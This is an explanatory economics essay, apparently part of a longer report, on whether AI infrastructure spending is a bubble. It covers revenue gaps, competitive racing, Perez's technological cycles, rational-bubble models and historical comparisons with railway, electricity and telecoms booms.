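The next month, Hendrix (2025) interviewed Cummings for the podcast episode *What Are the Implications if the AI Boom Turns to Bust?* Cummings said that Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon were spending about $400 billion a year on capital equipment and research, but he could find only $15 billion to $20 billion of revenue from their AI products. Bernstein and Cummings (2026) made a fuller estimate in *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*. They estimated that those four firms plus Oracle and SpaceX had spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion from it. They concluded that the gap between spending and revenue had widened, and that the revenue needed to close it, at least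 $2.4 trillion over six years, looked implausible.

A gap like this is normal while construction speeds up. Suppose every $100 billion of servers earns $25 billion a year for six years, starting the year after purchase, for a total of one and a half times its cost. A firm that spends $100 billion in the first year, $200 billion in the second and $400 billion in the third will have spent $700 billion and collected $100 billion, or 14 percent of what it spent. The six firms have collected 23 percent, although that is revenue before electricity and other running costs.

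By a rough calculation, AI revenue is growing faster than capital spending. Bernstein and Cummings's figures imply AI revenue of roughly $180 billion in 2026 and, if their count starts in January 2024, about $100 billion for 2024 and 2025 combined. That is about 16 cents of revenue per dollar of capital spending by the five largest builders in the first two years, and 23 cents in 2026. Some of the revenue comes from AI developers that the hyperscalers partly own, and the dollar gap between spending and revenue has grown. Still, the higher ratio counts against the claim that the firms are falling further behind.

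Bernstein still calls AI "probably a bubble" when he is "being disciplined", he said in a November conversation that Krugman (2026) published in *bubbel trubbel*. He described his view as speculative, said that AI would probably raise productivity significantly, and added a new worry about borrowing. He had sold some of his investments in the sector and held no shares in SpaceX.

### Racing for the same prize

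Experienced companies might build too much because they are competing for a market that only one or two of them can dominate.

In a made-up example, five firms compete for a market that will earn the winner $500 billion, before subtracting what it spent to compete. Each has spent $90 billion and has a 20 percent chance of winning, worth $100 billion on average. Each can now spend another $40 billion on a larger data centre. If only one firm does so, its chance rises to 40 percent, a gain worth $100 billion. If the other four do so and it doesn't, its chance falls to 5 percent, a loss of $75 billion. Both amounts are more than $40 billion, so all five firms spend the money, and each still has a 20 percent chance. They have then spent a total of $650 billion competing for $500 billion of profit.

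Each firm has now spent $130 billion on a chance worth $100 billion. It would have done better to stay out if it had foreseen the extra round of spending. Firms that see far enough ahead should therefore not spend more than the prize on average. They may do so if the spending escalates unexpectedly, or if staying out would mean losing existing business. Both are plausible for AI. According to AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending*, AI companies raised their capital spending plans by 131 percent between May 2025 and May 2026. A company that sells search advertising or office software may also reasonably fear losing customers to a rival with better AI.

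*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper by Rungcharoenkitkul, models such a contest. Firms in the model compete for a few dominant positions, and each ignores how its spending hurts its rivals' chances. He sets the model's numbers using company accounts and disclosed deals, and finds that investment is about 1.5 times the level that is best for society. If that ratio applied to the whole $1 trillion of AI investment in 2026, about $330 billion of it would be excessive.

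The ratio rises to about three when demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy little more when prices fall. A new data centre then mostly takes sales from other data centres instead of serving work that nobody would have paid for at the old price, so more of the construction is wasted.

This is a different standard from whether capacity earns back its cost. A data centre that wins customers from a rival may be profitable for its owner even if society gains almost nothing. Rungcharoenkitkul's model explains how a race could produce too much investment, but the result depends on assuming that a few firms will take most of the market, and the model is not independent evidence that they will.

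The industry resembles a race in some ways. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* counts only five companies that have been able to pay for a leading model, and judges that three of them have little success to show for it. Meta, one of the three, has still used AI to improve its advertising, so a company that falls behind may still get value from its equipment. Not every competitor spends as much as it can. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in February 2026 that if he bought enough computing to support $1 trillion of revenue and earned $800 billion, nothing could save him from bankruptcy.

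A race can be wasteful even if share prices are right. In the example, investors who understood the odds would value each firm's chance at $100 billion, whatever the firm had spent to get it, so the five chances together would be worth $500 billion, the same as the prize. There would be a valuation bubble if each firm's shareholders thought their own firm was the likely winner and the market valued the five chances at, say, $1 trillion. Even without a bubble, the losers' shares would fall when the winner became clear, but the winner's gain would equal their combined losses.

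### Competition and customers who switch

Winning the race is valuable only if the winner can charge high prices. If several suppliers survive with similar products, their customers may get most of the benefit. Krugman, a Nobel prize-winning economist, thinks this happened with the internet, where the companies that spent heavily in the 1990s captured little of the gain from an important technology. In *After the Bubble Bursts* (2026), he doubts that today's builders will capture enough of the gain either. Bivens, in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, adds that AI could raise productivity enormously and still fail to produce profits, and that this would be very good for most people.

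Suppose a piece of AI work saves a law firm $30. Doing it costs the supplier $2 in electricity, and the supplier needs another $6 to cover its chips. A supplier with no competitors could charge almost $30. Competition would push the price down towards $8, which would still cover the chips. But if two suppliers have idle chips, each would rather accept $3 than nothing, because it has already bought the chips. At that price the law firm keeps $27 of the $30 saving, and the supplier recovers only $1 of the $6.

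The effect of competition therefore depends on how much capacity there is. At $8 nobody has overinvested, but shares are overpriced if investors were expecting something nearer $30. At $3 the supplier has overinvested as well. Goldman Sachs' *Are US Stock Market Valuations Outpacing Fundamentals?* says investors assume that suppliers will capture a large part of AI's economic gains, and warns that competition could erode those gains. If that is right, strong competition would leave share prices too high even if every data centre paid for itself.

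Harvard economist Jason Furman told Krugman that competition might be strong because he sees little to keep people with one AI model. In search, by contrast, Google came to hold about 90 percent of the market. He said that a user who complains to Claude about the cost will get a suggestion to try ChatGPT, with a file to upload there and instructions for doing so. Furman also thinks that as models improve, older ones become good enough for most purposes. But he is undecided about whether there is a bubble, partly because even a small chance of enormous success could justify Anthropic's valuation.

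A customer who switches from Claude to ChatGPT still needs about as much computing, so switching mainly threatens the profits of the AI developers. A customer who settles for an older or smaller model may need much less computing, which also threatens the owners of data centres. Those owners would then need many more customers, or much more work from each, to keep their chips in use.

Some evidence suggests that users are switching from American to Chinese models. The *AI Bubble Monitor*, published by the Washington think tank CEPR, reports that usage of Chinese models was about 40 percent higher than usage of American models in the first week of July 2026, and that usage of American models fell that week. This is weak evidence about profits, because the week included a public holiday and usage is not revenue. *Russell's Teapot*, a working paper from the Institute for New Economic Thinking,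 goes further and lists a growing price war among its signs that the bubble has peaked.

### Storm's case that the technology will disappoint

Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, argues that the technology itself will disappoint, whereas Krugman's and Furman's arguments do not depend on AI failing. In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* (2025), Storm expects more than $5 trillion of data-centre investment over five years to fail because customers will not pay enough for the modest services that general-purpose language models can offer. He thinks specialised AI tools, such as those for protein science, will probably pay off because they need far less equipment.

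Much of Storm's argument rests on the claim that "scaling" (using ever more data and chips) already brings diminishing returns. But in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used OpenAI's records to measure how quickly new models were getting better at predicting unseen code. The models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Extra computing power alone should have produced a slowdown, so better methods probably explain much of the acceleration. Storm may be right that more chips are not enough by themselves, but he was wrong to expect progress to stall.

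Storm also argued that language models cannot reason, citing Apple research that included a test in which models failed to solve a puzzle even when given the method. That claim no longer holds for the best models. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

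His complaint that models are untrustworthy has held up better, though it applies to some models more than others. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. The firm reported a rate of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October. Guessing is still a problem for businesses that need reliable answers, but Gemini's low rate suggests that the fault is not inherent to language models.

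Storm wrote that the cost of running models was rising faster than revenue. Total costs can rise as people use AI more, but the cost of a given quality of work has fallen steeply. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This decline undercuts Storm's view that AI services are too expensive to sell at a profit. But it supports Furman's argument, because last year's best work soon becomes cheap enough for many companies to offer.

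Storm's prediction that shortages of equipment and grid connections would stretch construction from two years to seven or more has not come true so far. Higher prices explain part of this year's rise in spending, but Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) finds that the computing power of the chips sold is also growing rapidly. AllianceBernstein expects physical limits to slow and prolong the boom rather than stop it. The prediction is also hard to reconcile with Storm's forecast of an oversupply of AI services, since slow construction would keep capacity scarce and prices high.

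Storm also expected chips to become obsolete within two or three years. High rental prices for chips suggest this has not happened yet, but scarcity may be keeping old chips in use. His doubts about revenue do not depend on his technical claims, and better models have not resolved those doubts. If Krugman is right about competition, models could keep improving while their suppliers lose money.

### How defenders answer

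Customers are using the capacity that exists and want more, which is the most direct answer to claims of excess capacity. Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 36.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026, its fastest growth in 18 quarters, to an annualised $169 billion, according to theCUBE Research, a firm of technology analysts. That implies annualised revenue rose by about $45 billion in a year, roughly a third of Amazon's capital spending in 2025. This growth makes it hard to argue that the data centres already running are surplus. It is weaker evidence that those still under construction will be needed, because they will open alongside other companies' new data centres.

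The analysts at theCUBE Research also object to comparing AI spending with AI revenue, and would instead measure all the extra profit that the investment produces. The same servers can support a cloud business, a search engine or an advertising system, and Meta's return on AI may appear as higher advertising sales that nobody labels as AI revenue. This is a fair criticism of Bernstein and Cummings, whose figures may miss some of the benefit. But outsiders cannot easily tell how much of Meta's advertising growth comes from new AI servers, so the better measure is much harder to calculate.

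Defenders also point out that the main builders are large and profitable, unlike many dot-com companies. In October 2025 Nir Kaissar of Bloomberg noted that seven of the largest American technology firms had earned a 68 percent return on shareholders' equity, more than double what the leading firms earned at the height of the dot-com boom. Bernstein replied that, apart from the chipmaker Nvidia, almost all their profit growth came from older businesses. Cummings made a similar point to Hendrix. If a company spends $400 billion and gets back $50 billion, its shareholders lose $350 billion whether the money came from profits or loans.

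Cummings is right about the return, but profits do protect a company from bankruptcy if its investment fails. That protection is shrinking. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that capital spending by the five largest builders will exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time.

The spending may also reflect knowledge that outsiders lack. In Wachter and Wachter's model, firms invest heavily because they expect a rare boom in productivity, with the size of the boom chosen to match the rise in investment. If the firms are well informed, a large investment share is a reason to expect large gains. It is weaker evidence if the firms are racing each other. In the five-firm example, total spending rose from $450 billion to $650 billion while the prize stayed at $500 billion, so an observer who took the extra spending as a sign of higher expected profits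 would have been wrong.

Finally, the builders can slow down. They buy chips and start new sites over several years, so if revenue disappoints in 2027, they can cancel some of what they had planned for 2028. Bernstein and Cummings count all $5.7 trillion of planned spending from 2026 through 2030, so their total exaggerates how much the firms have already put at risk. But firms have signed contracts and leases for some of that capacity, and a company that cuts back alone may lose ground to its rivals. When the builders revised their plans in the year to May 2026, they more than doubled them.

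## The case that a technology can be real and its boom still end in a crash

Some scholars think a boom can be both a bubble and a normal stage of a new technology. They argue that important technologies usually arrive with a boom and a crash, so AI could transform the economy over the next few decades and still ruin many of the people who paid for its data centres. In the historical version of this argument, speculation causes the crash, but in two models from financial economics, a crash occurs even though investors make no mistakes.

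### Perez's sequence of installation, crash and deployment

The best-known historical account is *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, which the innovation scholar Carlota Perez published in 2002, during the slump after the dot-com crash. The analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2022), found it remarkable that she was arguing then that the internet was not a dead idea. Perez counts five technological revolutions since 1771. Each is a cluster of related inventions with its own infrastructure, such as canals, railways or the internet, and lasts more than half a century. In *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble*, Perez (2009) divides each revolution into two halves with a crash between them.

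The first half, which Perez calls installation, lasts two or three decades. Established firms and institutions resist new methods, and she thinks only fierce competition and pressure from the stock market can overcome this. Early successes make a few people very rich, and soon investors have more money than there are projects to fund. By this time engineers know what they can build, but investors overlook the risk that too few customers will pay for it. Canal builders, for example, could promise to connect almost any two rivers, but not that enough boats would pay to use the canal. Investors start buying shares for the expected rise in price instead of the dividends, and eventually the market crashes.

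The second half, deployment, brings two or three decades of steadier growth. Industrial firms rather than financiers direct investment, and the benefits reach more of the population. Perez calls these periods golden ages, but they do not follow automatically. As Perez explains in *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages* (2012), the recession after a crash lasts until governments create institutions that suit the new technology. Her two papers give these dates:

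| Main technologies | Start | Bubble | Crash | Recession | Golden age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories and canals | 1771 | Canal mania | 1793 | 1793–97 | Great British leap |
| Steam and railways | 1829 | Railway mania | 1847 | 1848–50 | Victorian boom |
| Steel and heavy engineering | 1875 | Railways, ports and ships for world trade | 1890–93 | 1890–95 | Belle Époque in Europe |
| Cars, oil and mass production | 1908 | Roaring twenties | 1929 | 1929–43 in the US | Post-war boom |
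| Computing and telecoms | 1971 | Internet mania, then the financial boom of the 2000s | 2000 and 2007–08 | 2007–? | Not yet |

Perez places AI within the computing revolution because it depends on the internet and powerful chips. In *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024), she compares AI to plastics, which spread through almost every industry midway through the age of mass production without being a revolution of their own. She allows that AI could also help bring about a sixth revolution, perhaps in biotechnology. In August 2025 she told a Financial Times columnist, whose article The Irish Times republished, "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash."

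By Perez's own dates, though, the computing revolution has already had its crash, so AI should belong to the deployment phase. She argues that deployment has not begun. In Lebdioui's *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (2025), she says that governments responded to the crashes of 2000 and 2008 with free money rather than reform, and speculation carried on.

The forecast changes if AI is instead the start of a sixth revolution, one of two scenarios in Creative Strategies' *The AI Bubble Question*. The five crashes in the table came 15 to 29 years after their revolutions began. If a sixth began with ChatGPT in 2022, the same timing would put its main crash between 2037 and 2051, although Perez notes that smaller booms and busts often come first. Her history gives a reason to expect a crash at some point, but it doesn't help much in judging whether one is near in 2026.

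### How rational investors can produce a bubble

Perez thinks investors lose touch with reality before a crash. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, show that share prices can rise and collapse even when they don't. Their model has a large "old economy" and a few small firms that use a new technology. Nobody knows how much the technology would add to productivity, but everyone learns by watching the small firms. Later the old economy either adopts the technology or doesn't, and the choice is permanent.

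At first, uncertainty raises the price of the new firms. Suppose one of them has $100 million of capital, reinvests everything it earns for 20 years and then pays it all out. The capital grows by 10 percent a year to $673 million if the technology works, and stays at $100 million if it fails. If both outcomes are equally likely, the expected payout is $386 million, compared with $265 million for a firm certain to grow by 5 percent a year. Investors ask for no extra return for this risk because the firm is a tiny part of their wealth.

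Good results then raise the chance of success, and the price rises further. But they also make it likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. Once it has, a failure would also hurt investors' other shares and their wages, so they would have the least money just when the new firm paid least. In the last row of this table, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to investors after a failure as after a success. The interest rate is zero throughout.

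| Stage | Chance of success | Expected payout | Value of the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early trials | 20% | $215 million | $215 million |
| Trials go well | 50% | $386 million | $386 million |
| Whole economy adopts | 60% | $444 million | $256 million |

The final value is (0.6 × 673 + 0.4 × 4 × 100) ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 4), or $256 million. The firm has lost a third of its value, although its prospects look better than ever. In effect, the annual rate at which investors discount the payout has risen from zero to about 2.8 percent.

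The effect can be larger in the model itself. When the expected gain in productivity is only just enough to justify adoption, the model's equations imply that

value with adoption ÷ value without adoption = e^(−γ × A² × σ²).

Here γ measures how much investors dislike risk, A is roughly the number of years over which a productivity gain compounds, and σ measures the remaining uncertainty about the size of that gain. With the model's standard settings (γ = 4, A = 18.2 and σ = 0.035), the ratio is about 0.2. A new firm would be worth about 80 percent less if people narrowly decided to adopt the technology than if they narrowly decided not to, even though its expected profits would be almost the same. People adopt it anyway because they expect to be richer despite lower share prices.

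Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories of an economy, which adopted the new technology in about 2 percent of them. In those histories, the new firms' shares rose and then fell on average, and the fall typically took about five years. The rise and fall were larger when the technology was more uncertain and when adoption came sooner. Across all 50,000 histories, investors earned on average the return they had expected. Economists who study only successful technologies will therefore see bubbles that investors at the time could not have predicted.

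### Evidence from the internet and American railways

Unlike most theories of investor mania, the model predicts that the new firms' shares will become more sensitive to the rest of the market as adoption becomes likely. Economists measure this sensitivity with "beta", the percentage by which a share tends to move when the market moves by 1 percent.

For the internet, Pástor and Veronesi used the Nasdaq index to represent the new firms and the other main American exchanges to represent the old economy. The Nasdaq quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000, then fell back to its 1996 level by October 2002. The other exchanges rose and fell much less. The Nasdaq's beta doubled from 1 to 2 between 1997 and mid-2002. Productivity growth also picked up at about the right time, as its three-year average rose from 1 percent a year in 2002 to 2.5 percent in 2004.

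The evidence for railways comes from New York Stock Exchange share prices for 1830 to 1861. Railway shares fell by 58 percent between June 1853 and October 1857, and other shares by 34 percent. The railways' beta rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856, the year builders completed the first railway bridge across the Mississippi. This evidence is weaker because each estimate of beta rests on only 36 monthly returns, and before 1848 there were never more than five railway shares with usable prices. There was also a banking panic in October 1857, although share prices had begun to fall several months earlier.

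In both cases, share prices help to date when adoption became certain, so they are not an independent check on the model's timing. The rise in beta is harder to dismiss, because investor overexcitement alone does not explain it.

Pástor and Veronesi's model fits AI only in part. The new firms in the model use the technology but do not sell it, as Amazon used the internet, so they gain nothing when everyone else adopts it. Nvidia and the hyperscalers would sell more chips and computing as adoption spread, which could offset the higher discount rate. Pástor and Veronesi also cite a later test by Hoberg and Phillips, who found strong support for the model in competitive industries but not in concentrated ones, and AI data centre construction is concentrated.

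The model also cannot justify building data centres, because Pástor and Veronesi assume that investment in the new technology is negligible until the economy adopts it. They say the model has no implications for investment. They think firms overinvested in internet infrastructure in the 1990s, perhaps partly because some investors were irrational. Their work shows that AI shares could crash without having been in a valuation bubble, but it does not show whether firms are overinvesting in AI.

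### Finding the limit of demand by reaching it

In *Informational overshooting, booms, and crashes*, Zeira (1997) considers a different uncertainty. Investors in his model can see that profits are growing but do not know when the growth will end.

Suppose a share has just paid a dividend of $5, the interest rate is 5 percent, and dividends grow by 10 percent a year. Each year there is a one-in-five chance that growth stops for good. The share would be worth $100 without growth, but the chance of more growth makes it worth about $149. After ten years of growth, the price has reached $388. If dividends then stop growing, the price immediately falls by one third to $259, although the company is paying as much as it did the year before. Investors who bought at $388 paid a fair price for the chance of further growth that did not happen. Those who bought at $149 still have a large gain, which fits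 Zeira's observation that prices after a crash are often higher than before the boom.

Zeira then adds investment to the model. Firms add capital as fast as they can, because each new unit is worth more than it costs, until the economy has all the capital it can use productively. Nobody knows that limit in advance. When firms reach it, investment stops and share prices crash at the same time.

In Zeira's model, full data centres would not be evidence against a bubble, because existing capacity earns good profits right up to the limit. High rents for AI chips would look the same a month before the crash as five years before it. Firms in the model stop building exactly at the limit, but real data centres take about two years to build. Their owners could therefore overinvest without being careless, because they would discover the limit with a good deal of capacity still under construction.

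The crash depends on growth stopping suddenly and permanently. If demand for AI slowed over several years, investors would lower their forecasts gradually, and builders would have time to cancel projects. Investors may learn from one another as well as from profits. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023), in *Herding through booms and busts*, model rational investors with different information about the quality of a new technology, and ask whether herding among them can cause swings in the whole economy.

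### What a failed AI boom would leave behind

Several writers argue that such bubbles can be useful. Janeway (2025), an economist and venture capitalist, calls the booms in railways, electricity and the internet "productive bubbles" because speculators paid for infrastructure whose returns nobody could have known in advance. Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber, whose book *Boom* is discussed in Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles*, add that a bubble can coordinate people, because a firm is more willing to develop one part of a new system if it believes that others are developing the rest.

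The usual example is fibre-optic cable. *Investment Ahead of Revenue* (Goswami, 2026) reports that 85 to 95 percent of installed fibre was unused at the height of the dot-com boom. Many of the companies that laid it went bankrupt, but the cable stayed in the ground and bandwidth became very cheap. Demand took about a decade to catch up. Not every boom leaves something so durable. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) points out that railways made many American canals redundant, and that a better technology could do the same to today's language models.

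Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the money spent on AI data centres goes on racks of chips, so the centres would keep their value less well than fibre. Suppose a company spends $67 billion on racks that last six years and $33 billion on land, buildings, power and cooling that last thirty, and that each loses value evenly over its life. If demand takes four years to recover after a crash, about $51 billion of the original $100 billion is left. If it takes ten years, as it did with fibre, only $22 billion is left and every chip needs replacing.

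The chips could be more useful than that after a crash. Sales of newer chips would fall, so the old ones would face less competition, and a buyer who got them cheaply from a bankrupt owner would need to earn little more than the cost of electricity. DeLong, an economic historian, expects a crash to make machine learning cheaper for everyone, as long as companies have funded most of the construction with shares rather than debt.

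Data-centre buildings and power connections are scarce today, unlike fibre in 2000. Goswami reports that less than 1 percent of rentable data-centre space in Northern Virginia, the largest American market, was empty in 2024. If AI needed less of this space, other computing could use some of it.

Trained models do not wear out, and copying them costs almost nothing. They lose commercial value when better ones appear, but a crash would probably slow that progress. Anyone can already download the open-weight models, which Goswami describes as close to the best, so these would remain available even if their developers failed. Specialists would also keep their skills. EconoFact describes an explosion in pay for the leading ones, and after a crash ordinary businesses might find them easier to hire. According to the J-curve argument, firms still have to reorganise their work around AI, so cheaper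 expertise could be more valuable to them than cheaper chips.

None of this means that a bubble benefits society on balance. Cheap fibre was partly a transfer from the investors who lost money to the customers who used it. Companies had used labour and materials to lay the cable years before anyone needed most of it. Defenders of the boom would have to show that the early start and the lessons learned were worth more than whatever else the money could have bought.

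The economist Mohamed El-Erian calls the AI boom a "rational bubble" in which some investors will lose money but "we will be much better off" overall, Wladawsky-Berger reports. The same article quotes another economist, Tyler Cowen, who notes that Amazon's shares eventually rose far above their dot-com peak. But Amazon was an exception, since more than half of listed dot-com companies went bankrupt or disappeared, according to Duke University.

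### Does the pattern predict anything?

Perez can date her phases with confidence only after they have ended. In 2012 she wrote that the pendulum was "ready to swing back" towards a golden age. In 2025 she was still waiting for it, and said that the installation period and the turning point after it had both been the longest on record. She also treats the crashes of 2000 and 2007–08 as one event. Her dates are so flexible that few sequences of events could contradict her theory.

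Carlota Perez argues that the length of the recession after a crash depends on politics, so it need not be regular. That is reasonable, but it means her theory can't predict timing. Her best evidence is her correct prediction, published in 2002, that the internet would outlive the dot-com crash and spread through the economy.

Five cases are also very few, and all five technologies succeeded, so they have the same selection problem as the comparison with electricity. A fair test would also include technologies that failed and technologies that spread widely without a crash. Pástor and Veronesi mention similar price patterns in electronics in the early 1960s and biotechnology in the early 1980s. These add to the number of cases, but they are well known because their prices rose and fell.

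A theory that allows AI to succeed and its investors to lose can also be hard to disprove. If AI shares collapse, believers can say that the crash has arrived, and if shares keep rising, they can say that it is still to come. This criticism of Perez is largely fair, but the two financial models are easier to test because they imply different kinds of crash. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, AI shares would fall while forecasts of AI profits held up, and the shares of ordinary companies would become more volatile. In Zeira's, AI shares would fall when AI profits stopped growing, even if profits did not shrink. If AI revenue fell and data centres stood empty, neither model would explain it, and a simpler explanation would be that the builders had misjudged the technology or its customers.

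## How AI investment compares with railways, electricity and telecoms

Both defenders and critics of the AI boom compare it with earlier booms. Railways and electricity permanently changed the economy, but many railway investors were ruined. The size of those booms might help show whether today's is unusual, but published figures for a single boom can differ by a factor of two or three. This is usually because one writer gives the peak year, another gives an average over decades, and a third adds up several years or counts other kinds of investment.

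On comparable measures, American AI investment in 2026 is well below the railway peaks in Britain and the United States but above the peak of the 1990s telecoms boom. It has risen about as much as total American spending on information technology did in the 1990s.

### British railways: 7, 13 or 20 percent of GDP

Railway shares in Britain doubled in price between 1843 and the autumn of 1845, then fell sharply, according to the economic historians' website Railway Mania. Construction peaked after share prices did. Parliament approved about 3,000 miles of track in 1845, roughly as much as in the previous fifteen years combined, and investment followed a few years later, according to FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania*. At its peak, railway investment was 7 percent of Britain's GDP and half of its total investment.

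The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* says that investment rose from 5 to 13 percent of British GDP between 1844 and 1847. The passage is about railways, but the figures almost certainly cover all British investment, because 13 percent is about twice the 7 percent figure for railways. Property Chronicle puts railway investment at £44 million in 1847. If that was 7 percent of GDP, 13 percent would have been about £82 million.

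Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial manias, puts British railway investment in the 1840s at 15 to 20 percent of GDP. This must be a total for the whole mania, since British investment of all kinds came to only 13 or 14 percent of GDP in the peak year. The Economist gives the same range for the decade and compares it with the 3 to 4 percent of GDP that American AI firms had invested over four years. By the end of 2026, the five largest builders will have spent about $1.55 trillion in four years. Even if all of that counts as AI investment in the United States, it is about 5 percent of one year's US GDP.

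Railways also took up a far larger share of British investment than AI does of American investment. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the five builders' spending equals about 14 percent of American private fixed investment in 2026 and 19 percent in 2027, while the British railways accounted for half of all investment. If AI construction stopped, most other American investment could in principle continue.

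### American railways: 2.4 percent on average, 5 or 6 at the peak

Investment in American railways averaged 2.4 percent of GDP in the 1870s and 1880s. It came close to 6 percent near the start of that period and fell to 0.3 percent in the depression after 1893. Bloomberg columnist Justin Fox calculated these shares from modern GDP estimates and the long investment series in a 1960 book by the economist Melville Ulmer, in an article that Advisor Perspectives republished.

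Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, gives almost the same average, 2.5 percent, but a lower peak of nearly 5 percent, or $400 million a year. GDP figures for the 1870s are estimates, which could explain the gap. $400 million is 5 percent of GDP if GDP was $8 billion, and 6 percent if it was $6.7 billion.

The widely quoted figures of 2.5 and 6 percent are therefore the average and the peak for the same railways, and AI spending looks much larger when compared with the average. In July 2025 the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky, quoted in Willison (2025), put AI spending at about 20 percent of the railways' peak as a share of GDP. It would have been about half of their average. Columbia Business School confused the average with the peak when it described AI investment averaging 2.8 percent of GDP as larger than the railway boom "at its peak". That would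 be above the railways' average but only about half their peak.

An average also doesn't show how unevenly the money arrived. Ahamed counts three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. The network grew from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872, but companies duplicated one another's routes and built in states too thinly populated to supply enough traffic. By the autumn of 1872, barely 100 of the 350 railway companies paid dividends. In September 1873, the bank of Jay Cooke, who was trying to finance a second line to the Pacific, closed. Within two years, a third of the country's railway bonds had stopped paying interest. The crash set back construction by about five years, and then investors returned for two more booms.

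### Electricity and the two booms of the 1990s

The figures for electrification are the least reliable. In a March 2026 draft of his paper on AI financing, Van Nieuwerburgh gives average investment as 1.1 percent of GDP for 1905 to 1925. Aigazine cites the analysts Melius Research as putting it at 4 percent for the 1920s. Both could be right if spending peaked after 1925, or if Melius also counts factory motors and home wiring. But Melius dates the railways' 6 percent to the 1880s, about a decade after the peak in Ulmer's series, so its electricity figure deserves less weight.

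Americans lost a lot of money on electric-light companies in the late 1800s, according to The Economist. It cites a history by Alasdair Nairn in which all the largest lighting companies changed hands when they ran short of cash.

Estimates of telecoms investment during the boom range from 0.8 to 1.5 percent of GDP. The best figure for the peak is probably 1.2 percent. Noahpinion's *Will data centers crash the economy* takes this figure from a 2004 study by the economist Mark Doms, who put American telecoms capital spending at $120 billion in 2000. The often-repeated figure of 1 percent comes from a chart by Kedrosky that shows spending in 2020, when companies were building 5G networks. Wachter and Wachter put the 1990s peak at about 1.5 percent. Van Nieuwerburgh's figures are lower because they are averages for 1996 to 2003, including the years after the crash. He raised his average from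 0.8 percent in March to 1.1 percent in September.

*The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok 2026) also gives a peak of 1.2 percent in 2000. Torsten Slok is chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, whose telecoms series adds up the spending of selected companies. In February, Apollo (2026) listed ten of them, including network operators such as AT&T and WorldCom and the equipment makers Cisco, Nortel and Nokia. The list includes some spending outside the United States and leaves out smaller American operators, so the match with Doms's figure may be partly luck.

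Telecoms was only part of the 1990s boom. Businesses of every kind were also buying computers and software. Fox finds that investment in all IT equipment and software peaked at 4.6 percent of GDP at the end of 2000. Ahamed says it rose from 3 percent to nearly 5 percent in five years. American AI investment in 2026 is therefore about one and a half times the telecoms peak but well under half the IT peak.

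Telecoms is the closer comparison in one respect, because a hyperscaler, like a company laying fibre, builds partly for customers it hopes to find. Aldasoro and colleagues observe in their January bulletin that firms using IT drove the 1990s boom, whereas firms producing it are driving today's. A company that bought its own computers in 1999 had already decided that it wanted them. But some of the shift from users to producers is only a change in who owns the machines. A retailer that would have bought servers in 1999 may now rent them from Amazon, so part of Amazon's spending replaces spending by its customers.

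The table sets the booms side by side, using Goldman Sachs' estimate for AI.

| Boom | Share of GDP | Rise in the share | Duration | Life of the assets | Investors | Use of the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | 7% at the peak | At most 7 points | Investment rose for about 3 years | Many decades | Share prices doubled, then fell dramatically | The new lines became the backbone of England's network |
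| American railways | 2.4–2.5% on average in the 1870s and 1880s; 5–6% at the peak | Peak was 2.5 to 3.5 points above the average | Three booms from 1869 to 1896 | Many decades | A third of bonds stopped paying interest after the 1873 crash | Track doubled from 1865 to 1872 and kept growing after the crash |
| American electrification | 1.1% on average, 1905–25 | No reliable figure | About 20 years | Decades | Heavy losses on early lighting companies | From under 5% of factory power in 1900 to nearly 80% in 1929 |
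| American telecoms, 1990s | 1.2% at the peak | 0.4 points | Late 1990s to 2000 | About 15 years | Many fibre companies went bankrupt | Demand took about a decade to catch up with the cable |
| All American IT, 1990s | 4.6% at the peak | About 2 points | 1994 to 2000 | A few years for computers | The Nasdaq fell back to its 1996 level | Computers and the internet spread through most offices |
| American AI | 1.8% in 2026, still rising | 1.8 points since 2022 | About 3 years so far | About 6 years for chips, 30 for buildings | Not yet known | A quarter of businesses use it |

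### Whether AI is already the larger boom

Goldman Sachs bases its view that the AI boom is normal on a range of 2 to 5 percent of GDP. American AI investment is still just below that range, and the bank forecasts that it will be in the lower half in 2028. Briggs adds that the share would stay comfortably within the range even if analysts raised their 2027 forecasts substantially.

American AI investment could rise to more than two and a half times its present share of GDP and still be within the range. Staying within the range would not rule out a crash, however. American railways and 1990s IT both peaked near the top of the range, and both booms ended in crashes. Telecoms investors lost heavily in a boom that peaked below the range.

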